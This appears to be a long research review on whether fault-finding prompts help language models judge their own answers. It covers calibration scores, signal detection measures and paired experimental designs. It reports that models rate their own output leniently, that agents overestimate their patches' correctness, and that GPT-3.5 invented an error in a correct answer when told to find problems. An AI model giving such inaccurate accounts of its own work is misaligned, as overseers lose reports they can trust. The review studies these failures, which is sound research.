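# Does adversarial framing improve a language model's assessment of its own answers?

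## How can a model be asked to judge its own answers?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. The model that answered a question can also take that answer as input and return a verdict, such as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, a score out of ten, or a probability of success. Self-assessment means any such judgment by a model of an answer that came from the same underlying model. Developers already depend on it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents, which are models that edit and run code with little supervision and often review their own changes before anyone merges them. Other systems have a model approve or block its own output before a user sees it.

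If a model judges its own answers poorly, the review adds computation and false confidence. One proposed remedy is adversarial framing, which tells the model to find what is wrong with an answer instead of asking whether it is correct. Framing here means the request's wording, its place in the conversation and the information it gives about the answer's author. Adversarial framing may help the model tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may just make the model harsher on both.

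### One wrong answer, three requests

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the mean of a list of numbers, and returns 0 if the list is empty. The model writes:

```
def mean(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The function works on any list with numbers in it, but it divides by zero and crashes on an empty list, so it fails the task as the user stated it.

An adversarial critic is a model under instructions to look for faults before it gives a verdict, or instead of giving one. A prompt for it might read:

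> Below are a task and a function written for it. Find the problems: edge cases, failures, missed requirements. List them, then give the probability that the function is correct.

An inline checker assesses the answer inside the conversation that produced it. The task and the function are already there, so the prompt can be very short:

> Does the function you just wrote do what I asked? Answer yes or no.

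A separate judge is a new call to the model. It sees the answer but none of the conversation behind it, and someone has to paste the material in:

> Here is a task, followed by a proposed solution. Does the solution meet every requirement of the task? Give a probability from 0 to 100.

### What the three labels mix together

"Adversarial" describes the wording of a request, while "inline" and "separate" describe where the request sits. An adversarial critic can therefore be inline or separate, and researchers have built both. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, told models to find problems with an answer in the same conversation that had produced it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, handed a finished code change, or patch, to a new agent running the same model and told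 that agent to look for bugs. Both teams also tried more neutral requests, which gives four combinations:

| | Neutral wording | Fault-finding wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Huang and colleagues: verify whether your answer is correct, and explain | Huang and colleagues: review your previous answer and find problems with it |
| New context | Kaddour and colleagues: review this patch and estimate the chance that it is correct | Kaddour and colleagues: find edge cases, failure modes and gaps, then estimate the chance |

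An experiment that compares a neutral inline checker with a fault-finding separate judge changes both the wording and the context. If the judge does better, the result won't show which change was responsible.

A prompt's wording includes both the persona it gives the model and what it assumes about the answer. "Find the problems" assumes there are some, whereas "what bugs can you find?" allows for there being none. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) casts the model as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic", but tells it not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and provides the reply "No errors found" for answers that hold up. Because this prompt combines a harsh persona with a neutral instruction, its results would be hard to count as evidence for or against adversarial wording.

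A model can be asked to rate its own answer in at least three settings: in the same response as the answer, in a later turn, or in a new context where the user presents the answer. Khullar and colleagues test these three separately.

A prompt can also indicate who wrote the answer, either through an explicit statement or through the text's position, since anything in the model's own earlier turn looks like the model's own work. An explicit statement alone seems to matter little. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier judgments that the prompt attributed either to Opus 4.6 itself or to a different model, with the rest of the request unchanged. Its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Khullar and colleagues likewise report a very weak effect from explicit statements and a much stronger one from position. They call the resulting leniency self-attribution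 bias.

The prompt can also misstate who wrote the answer. In the "self-critique" condition of *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model solves a problem and then gets its solution back in a fresh prompt that describes it as a student's work. By the definitions above, this setup has a separate judge and a false author.

The last variable is effort. Kaddour and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of wording. Their neutral and fault-finding reviewers ran the same model on the same patches, both in a new context and with permission to read files. But the fault-finding reviewer took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52 per patch, against 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the neutral one. The wording may work partly or entirely by making the reviewer read more. If entirely, a neutral reviewer told to spend as long on the patch would do equally well.

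### Assessing an answer and repairing it

A model can point out that its code crashes on an empty list without fixing the code, or fix the code without pointing out the problem. Many experiments ask for both a verdict and a revision but report only how accuracy changed after the revision.

That change depends on several quantities. Let *p* be the share of answers that were right to begin with (the base rate), *h* the share of wrong answers that the model flags (hits), and *f* the share of right answers that it flags (false alarms). Let *r* be the chance that a flagged wrong answer becomes right on revision, and *d* the chance that a flagged right answer becomes wrong. If the model revises only what it flags, then

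change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *h* × *r* − *p* × *f* × *d*

Only *h* and *f* describe the assessment. The other terms describe the mix of answers and the quality of the revising.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured each of these on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 correctly, then accepted or rejected each of its 100 solutions and revised the ones it rejected. It rejected 41 of the 48 wrong answers (85%), but also 18 of the 52 right ones. Accuracy rose from 52% to 58%, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.146).

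The false alarms did little harm because the model returned its original answer in 15 of the 18 cases. It changed its answer in the other three, and all three became wrong. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have ended at 43%, well below the starting point, even with the same verdicts from the reviewer. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught only 56% of the wrong answers and rejected one right answer, and accuracy rose to 64%. Tanveer describes the experiment as a pilot, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could have inflated the rejections.

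A model's accuracy can also stay about the same even when it detects errors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. On a four-choice mathematics test, they found evidence that models detect some of their own errors, yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. For most models, the second pass was statistically hard to distinguish from answering again. Human annotators under the same protocol improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average.

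Revising can improve a model's accuracy even when the model detects few or none of its errors, because a second attempt fixes some mistakes the model never flagged. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them on revision. The correction rate fell to 12.8% when the model was also given its own guess about where the error was.

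Self-correction sometimes appears to help because the revision prompt contains better instructions than the original prompt. Huang and colleagues re-ran a writing task in which the text had to include all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt had not made clear that every concept was required, but the feedback prompt had. With those prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When the researchers put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage started at 81.8% and fell to 75.1% after self-correction.

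There is still a reasonable case for scoring repairs. Tang and colleagues had graduate students examine model critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. In 26% of cases, the critique reached the right verdict through poor analysis, for instance by calling a wrong solution wrong while missing the real error. Tang and colleagues therefore grade a critique by the corrected answer that follows it. This suits someone who wants useful critiques, but if the question is whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, it brings *r* and *d* back into the score.

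### History: 2022 to 2025

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models on four separate tasks: summarising a passage on a given topic, saying whether a summary contained flaws, writing a critique of it, and improving it. Model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws.

The team then compared three abilities on one scale. The generator's score was the average quality of its answers. For the discriminator, they sampled two answers, used the model's yes-or-no judgments about flaws to choose one, and measured the quality of that answer. For the critic, they chose based on how severe the model's written critiques were, with people deciding which critiques were valid. On summaries, the discriminator beat the critic, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean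 that the models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their written critiques. The pattern also held on a logic puzzle, but it reversed on addition and on a reading test.

The critique task is directly relevant to adversarial framing because it forced the model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. The team used a separate flaw score, the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", to decide whether to ask for a critique. They also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one.

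Huang and colleagues tested self-correction without an answer key, tools or human comments. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, so in effect the researchers had made the assessment themselves. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round.

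The researchers also varied the wording of the request, and no version was clearly better. On GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was told to verify its answer. On the common-sense test, the request to verify did more harm, lowering accuracy from 64.0% to 24.0%, compared with 37.5% for the request to report problems. All the models in the study are now long out of date, and the scores also depend on how well the models repaired their answers.

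By 2025 the results had become more mixed. Tang and colleagues ran six models on eight tests, and self-critique changed the models' average accuracy by between −5.1 and +3.3 percentage points. Five of the six got worse. The exception was o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the group (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Its gain is hard to interpret because its accuracy rose 24.0 points on college mathematics but fell 28.0 on a science test. Its first-pass score on college mathematics was also only 20.1%, about half what the other five models scored, so part of the improvement may reflect an unusually bad first pass.

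### Two explanations for what fault-finding does

Kaddour and colleagues give a reason to expect adversarial framing to help. They say that a model asked whether a patch is correct looks for evidence that it is and rarely tries to break it, much as people with confirmation bias do. Asking for bugs makes the model's task to refute the patch, so it may catch a fault it would otherwise have missed.

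The rival explanation is that a model told to find faults will report some whether or not they exist, because the request calls for them. In one example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that two yogurts a day, at four for $5, cost $75 over 30 days. When told to find problems with its answer, it said it had made a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50. On another question it apologised for an error, redid the sum and got the same correct total of 260. These examples don't show how often this happens, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a similar tendency across code reviews. When models were asked for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict, they flagged more potential issues but also rejected more correct code.

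A fault-finding prompt could help a model notice real errors and also lead it to report false ones. Running a neutral prompt and a fault-finding prompt on two versions of a function that computes a mean, one that crashes on an empty list and one repaired to return 0, can show how much of each effect is present. If looking for faults helps, the fault-finding prompt should produce more flags on the broken version and mostly leave the repaired one alone. If the request itself generates the complaints, flags should rise on both. The test needs the repaired version because a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the broken one. Probability estimates raise the same difficulty. Lowering all of them can bring an overconfident model's estimates closer to its true success rate, which improves calibration, without separating good answers from bad any better, which is called discrimination.

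## What would count as a better assessment?

A harsher reviewer can look better or worse than a neutral one depending on which score the researcher reports. The usual scores for probability estimates all use the reviewer's estimated probability *p* that an answer is correct and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

### Scores for probability estimates

Kaddour and colleagues define overconfidence as the average estimate minus the base rate:

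overconfidence = mean of *p* − share of answers that are correct

Estimates that are far too high on some answers and far too low on others can cancel out and give an overconfidence of zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this cancelling. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by estimate (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that were correct:

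ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − mean estimate in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *y*)²

AUROC takes every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer and asks how often the correct one has the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = share of pairs ranked correctly + ½ × share of pairs tied

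The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every cut-off. Measuring that area gives the same number as counting pairs.

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates all its estimates by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. They think this makes AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, where people and other programs act on the numbers. But ignoring such shifts is an advantage when comparing a neutral prompt with a fault-finding one, because a reviewer can't raise its AUROC by lowering every estimate equally.

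### Three reviewers of the same hundred answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 30 are correct. A neutral reviewer gives every answer a 0.80 chance of being correct, and a harsh reviewer gives every answer 0.65. A discerning reviewer gives the correct answers 0.75 and the wrong ones 0.55. The table also includes a constant forecast of 0.30, the base rate.

| Reviewer | Estimate for correct answers | Estimate for wrong answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
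|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Harsh | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Discerning | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Constant base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

All the neutral reviewer's estimates fall into one bin, where the average estimate is 0.80 and 30% of the answers are correct, so its ECE is 0.50. For the Brier score, each of the 30 correct answers contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each of the 70 wrong ones contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.46. All 2,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

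The discerning reviewer's estimates fall into two bins. In one, the estimate is 0.75 and every answer is correct, a gap of 0.25. In the other, the estimate is 0.55 and every answer is wrong, a gap of 0.55. The average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin, is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.46.

The harsh reviewer has a better ECE than the discerning one. But its estimates contain no information about which answers are right, so someone using it could only accept or reject all 100 answers together. A cut-off at 0.65 on the discerning reviewer's estimates would keep the 30 correct answers and discard the other 70.

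This ranking also depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, all the discerning reviewer's estimates would fall in the same bin, its ECE would drop to 0.31, and it would rank above the harsh reviewer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

The neutral, harsh and discerning reviewers rank in a sensible order by Brier score, but the score also improves by 0.13 from neutral to harsh, where only the level of the estimates changed. The constant forecast even scores slightly better than the discerning reviewer. A lower Brier score alone therefore doesn't show that a reviewer has become better at telling answers apart.

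### Why a constant forecast has perfect calibration

A forecast of 0.30 for every answer puts all the answers into one bin, where the average estimate and the share correct are both 0.30, so the gap is zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as one reason not to judge confidence by calibration alone. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that the problem extends beyond ECE, since on the calibration measures known until then, always predicting the base rate did at least as well as reporting the true probability of each outcome.

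Sampling noise raises the ECE of even a reviewer that reports the exact chance that each answer is correct. If such a reviewer assesses 100 answers whose chances are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds only ten answers, and the share that are correct will usually differ from the average estimate. The reviewer's ECE would average about 0.10, even though no reviewer could give better estimates with the same information. ECE differences of a few hundredths are therefore hard to interpret on a test of this size.

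### Recalibration

Someone who has a set of answers already marked right or wrong can correct a reviewer's estimates without changing its prompt. Platt scaling is a common way to do this:

new estimate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w* × *s* + *b*)))

Here *s* is the reviewer's original score, usually the log-odds of its estimate *p*, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). *w* stretches or compresses the scores, and *b* shifts them all up or down. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) describes fitting both numbers to the marked answers, using a loss that penalises estimates far from the outcomes. If *w* is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

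The neutral reviewer's 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and the base rate of 0.30 corresponds to −0.85, so a shift of −2.23 turns every 0.80 into 0.30. The harsh reviewer's scores need a smaller shift, −1.47, to reach 0.30. After recalibration, both reviewers have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.5. The discerning reviewer improves much more, because the fit moves its 0.75 towards 1 and its 0.55 towards 0, which brings both its ECE and its Brier score close to 0.

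*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) concluded that simple recalibration methods can effectively remedy miscalibration in neural networks, and that the simplest, temperature scaling, is often the best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as Platt scaling with the shift term, *b*, fixed at zero. Without a shift, an estimate above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so temperature scaling could never bring 0.80 down to 0.30 for a reviewer that is overconfident about mostly wrong answers.

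A prompt that lowers every estimate by about the same amount, as Kaddour and colleagues found with one of their three coding agents, does only what recalibration could do. Unlike recalibration, the prompt needs no marked answers, but without them nobody knows how far the estimates should fall. If 80 of the 100 answers had been correct, the neutral reviewer's 0.80 would have been perfectly calibrated and the harsh reviewer's ECE would have been 0.15. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* points out that calibration depends on the dataset as well as the model's confidence. A fault-finding prompt that improves calibration on difficult tasks could make it worse on easy ones, where the model is usually right.

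### Scores for yes-or-no verdicts

Many reviewers only accept or reject answers. Their basic scores are the hit rate *H*, the share of wrong answers they flag, and the false-alarm rate *FA*, the share of correct answers they flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, turns these rates into separate measures of ability and strictness. It assumes that each answer gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong. Wrong answers tend to give more evidence than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, and the reviewer flags any answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

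Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive *c* means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence to flag an answer, and a negative *c* means it needs little.

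Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. The *z* values are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and *c* is 0.51. When told to be strict, the reviewer flags 80% of wrong answers and about 24% of correct ones. The *z* values become 0.84 and −0.69, so d′ is still 1.53 but *c* falls to −0.07. The reviewer catches more errors but is no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

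Whether the stricter setting raises accuracy depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 30% are wrong, the stricter setting lowers accuracy from 81% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 90%) to 77%. If 70% are wrong, it raises accuracy from 69% to 79%.

| Reviewer | *H* | *FA* | d′ | *c* | Accuracy if 30% are wrong | Accuracy if 70% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 81% | 69% |
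| Told to be strict | 80% | 24% | 1.53 | −0.07 | 77% | 79% |

The strict instruction breaks even when about 42% of the model's answers are wrong. A researcher would report an improvement on a benchmark that the model mostly fails, but harm on an easier one. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that judges building damage from images, also warns that if many of the buildings in a test are unsafe, a readiness to call buildings unsafe can raise accuracy even when the model gets no better, or gets worse, at distinguishing safe buildings from unsafe ones.

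Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the wrong answers and accuracy on the correct answers with equal weight, removes the effect of the mix but not of the threshold. In the example, it rises from 75% to 78% only because the strict reviewer's threshold is closer to the midpoint. Two models can also have similar balanced accuracy but opposite habits. Dong and colleagues compared two models on a test of when to call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

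### Does signal detection theory fit language models?

Separating d′ from *c* is useful only if a change that should affect strictness alone leaves d′ unchanged. Several studies from 2026 tested this on language models. None of them prompted a model to find faults in its own answers, so they show how far to trust the measure, not what adversarial framing does.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six open-weight models and their fine-tuned versions judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some prompts stated what share of the texts were AI-written. In theory, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should make a model more likely to answer "AI" but no better at recognising AI text. Across 72 comparisons, *c*, which measures bias toward one answer, moved by 1.19 on average, and d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, moved by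 0.14. The change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons, with no consistent direction.

In many of the comparisons, a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, which limits how far the criterion *c* can shift. In the 14 comparisons Laubrock found without this problem, *c* always shifted reliably, while d′ did so in only three and changed by an average of 0.10 across all 14. Swapping the order of the two answer options also changed *c* (by 0.78) much more than d′ (by 0.16). The theory therefore fits these models approximately, but many of them could barely tell the two kinds of text apart, so we learn less about how stable d′ is in a good reviewer.

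Laubrock also compared the models' shifts with those of an ideal observer, for whom moving from 20% to 80% adds 2.77 to the log-odds of answering "AI". Five of the six fine-tuned models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times as much, although the size of the overreaction depended on how the sentence was worded. An instruction to find the problems in an answer gives no percentage, but it suggests that problems are common. If models overreact to that suggestion in the same way, their threshold could move a long way without any change in what they detect.

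Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by intervening inside the model. They asked models whether a tool suits a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used rules to determine the correct answers. They found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with answering yes, added it to make the model readier to act, and then trained the original model to imitate the altered version. In four models the criterion moved towards acting, with no significant change in sensitivity, which they measured as the slope of a curve fitted to the answers. This measure is similar to d′ but on a different scale. For two of the models the data ruled out anything more than a small change in sensitivity, and for the other two the test was too imprecise to tell.

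On six other benchmarks, the trained models' results followed the same pattern as the strict reviewer's. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points for models that had been too reluctant to act before training. For models that had been too ready to act, it usually fell by up to four points or stayed within the margin of error, though in one case it fell by about ten points.

Prompts may shift a model's criterion less cleanly than changes to its activations do. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a system prompt meant to make them more conservative when answering factual questions. The prompt moved the criterion, *c*, by only 0.01 to 0.11 but reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. Cacioli concludes that the prompt disrupted the models' processing rather than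 cleanly shifting the criterion.

Another possible explanation is that the models wrote new answers under the new prompt, so what they were assessing may have changed too. Cacioli's main experiment had this problem. He raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, and expected only the criterion to move. AUROC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15, while one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. He attributes the failed prediction partly to temperature changing the answers. In the human experiments behind the theory, by contrast, the observer judges the same stimulus whatever the threshold.

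Cacioli's data also contradict the assumption of equal widths. In all 42 conditions, models' scores for their correct answers varied more than their scores for their wrong ones. For the two instruction-tuned models, the spread for wrong answers was around 0.6 times the spread for correct ones. If a reviewer's evidence had similarly unequal widths, the d′ formula could show an improvement when there was none. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example lowered its threshold until it flagged 24% of correct answers. With unequal widths, it would flag about 89% of wrong answers rather than 80%, and the formula would give a d′ of 1.93 instead of 1.53, although only the threshold had moved.

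This may not happen with reviewers, since Cacioli measured the probability a model assigned to its answer while writing it, not a verdict on the answer afterwards. Still, it is a good reason to collect graded estimates and calculate AUROC, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curves. Laubrock did this and derived d′ from AUROC as √2 × *z*(AUROC), so unequal widths can't explain the drift in his results. By this formula, a d′ of 1.53 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86.

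The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Using a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths, Cacioli found that Mistral separated its right and wrong answers better than Llama (1.97 to 1.39), even though Mistral's ECE was slightly worse. But Llama had the higher AUROC (0.77 to 0.71), and Cacioli warns that Mistral's d′ depended heavily on how he binned the scores.

### How large a change in d′ is convincing?

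*FearCaut-Qwen* treats a change as a pure criterion shift if *c* moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. Laubrock's average drift of 0.14 would fail that test, even though the manipulation should not have changed d′. The tolerance for d′ also looks small compared with sampling error. If the reviewer with 60% hits and 10% false alarms assesses 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the standard error of d′ is about 0.3. A fault-finding prompt that raised d′ by 0.1 or 0.2 on a test of that size would be little evidence of better discrimination.

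Very high hit rates cause a further difficulty, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers usually add half a case to the count of hits and one case to the count of wrong answers, and do the same for false alarms:

adjusted *H* = (wrong answers flagged + 0.5) ÷ (all wrong answers + 1)

This adjustment had a large effect in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Of the studies here, its task is the closest to reviewing an answer. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements and a set of customer reviews. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the reviews always contained the evidence of the fault. Chen and colleagues varied how much checking each recommendation claimed, from none to a long list of verification steps.

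When the customer reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with a detailed one. Hits stayed at 99% to 100%, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%, and *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss of accuracy to the criterion, because d′ did not decline (it went from 2.42 to 2.66). The rise in false alarms is clear, but it is less certain that d′ held steady. When every wrong recommendation is caught, d′ depends on how the 100% hit rate is adjusted, and that adjustment depends on the number of trials. Ten times as many trials with the same rates would have given a d′ of about 3.3. The errors were too easy to catch for the results to show whether the models had become better or worse at finding them.

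A pure criterion shift can still be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculated the trade-off for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. The detailed account eliminated about 7 missed errors and added about 105 false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If a reviewer reports its confidence, and that confidence differs between right and wrong verdicts, a user can make this trade by moving the confidence cut-off instead of changing the prompt. The confidence of gemma-3-27b did differ, averaging 91.3 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. For qwen3-next-80b, the most severe of the five, the figures were 94.9 and 94.4, so no cut-off could have removed many of its false alarms without also discarding sound verdicts.

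## How can the framings be compared fairly?

No score can separate two framings if they assess different answers. A critic that gets the harder problems may do worse than a neutral checker for reasons unrelated to its instructions. A paired design avoids this by having every framing assess the same answers:

1. Have the model answer each question once, using a request that doesn't mention review.
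2. Save the answers and never regenerate them.
3. Mark each answer right or wrong without involving the reviewer, for instance with an answer key or, for code, with tests that the model hasn't seen.
4. Show the model every answer under every framing, starting from the same saved material each time so that one assessment can't influence the next.
5. Compare the verdicts answer by answer.

### A worked comparison

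Suppose a neutral prompt and a fault-finding prompt each produce a verdict on the same 100 answers:

| | Fault-finding verdict correct | Fault-finding verdict incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral verdict correct | 52 | 8 |
| Neutral verdict incorrect | 18 | 22 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, because the new prompt corrects 18 verdicts and spoils 8. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain that split. It ignores the 74 answers on which the prompts did equally well or badly. If neither prompt were better, each of the other 26 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of 8 or fewer heads in 26 tosses:

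p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] ÷ 2²⁶ = 2 × 2,533,987 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.076

C(26,*k*) is the number of ways to get *k* heads in 26 tosses. By the usual 0.05 standard, this ten-point gain on 100 answers is inconclusive. The evidence would be even weaker if each prompt had assessed a separate set of 100 answers (p of about 0.14). If the new prompt had corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled 2, the gain would also be ten points, but p would be 0.013.

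Accuracy may also rise only because the threshold is stricter, as in the earlier example. Suppose 70 of the 100 answers are wrong, and all 26 changes are answers newly flagged as wrong. The fault-finding prompt catches 18 more wrong answers, raising hits from 33 to 51 out of 70, and rejects 8 more right ones, raising false alarms from 3 to 11 out of 30. Accuracy rises by ten points, but d′ falls from 1.21 to 0.95. With so few answers, the fall could easily be chance, but the result shows no sign of better discrimination. The comparison should therefore count changes separately for right and wrong answers.

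### How much does rewording change verdicts?

If an experiment compares one neutral prompt with one fault-finding prompt, any difference in the results could come from incidental wording rather than the framing. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how large such differences can be. Six models responded once to each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response was harmful. Zhang varied two features of the judge's prompt while keeping the definition of harm the same. The judge was told to assess the response either claim by claim or as a whole, and was given either the persona of a safety expert or no persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, which made twelve prompts and 28,812 judgments in total.

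These are the percentages of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful:

| Wording | By claim, persona | By claim, no persona | Whole response, persona | Whole response, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

A researcher who tested only one wording of each prompt could have concluded either that the persona is harsher or that it is more lenient, depending on the wordings chosen. In the claim-by-claim columns, the persona's third wording is 15.5 points harsher than the other prompt's second wording, but its second wording is 21.8 points more lenient than the other prompt's third.

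Comparisons within a row are much steadier, and the persona changes the rate by between −5.8 and +2.7 points. Zhang describes the wordings as independent, but the third gave the highest rate in every column, so the prompts in a row probably share something. This suggests writing paraphrases in matched sets, where the neutral and fault-finding versions differ only in the words that set the framing.

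Across all six models, the persona lowered the average rate from 12.9% to 11.4%, and judging the response as a whole raised it from 10.7% to 13.6%. The largest gap between wordings of the same condition averaged 10.8 points. Changing the prompt moved the rate by 39.6 points on copyright requests but not at all on harassment, where the judge never found harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the prompts differ in strictness but can't show which is most accurate.

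Rewording doesn't always matter this much. Khullar and colleagues tried several phrasings of their new-context prompt, such as "objectively judge this", and found only minor changes.

### Separating wording from random variation

A model may also give different verdicts when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated this noise from the effect of wording. They gave 25 models 880 items from datasets with human labels and put each item to each model four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The cost of rewording is how much less often a model agrees with itself across wordings than on an exact repeat:

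cost of rewording = agreement on an exact repeat − agreement across wordings

The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same developer, the loss clearly exceeded 2 points only in the first two tasks.

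Subtracting the noise can also hide an effect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through an agent harness (software that manages a model's calls and tools), its agreement on exact repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its agreement across wordings also fell, but the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 because agreement on repeats was already low. The researchers therefore don't interpret results where agreement on repeats is below 90%.

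A study of self-assessment should run every framing through the same interface and repeat each prompt unchanged to measure how much verdicts vary between runs. If repeating the neutral prompt changes 20 verdicts in 100, then 26 changes under a fault-finding prompt would be unremarkable. They could still be evidence that the framing helps if far more of them were corrections than new errors.

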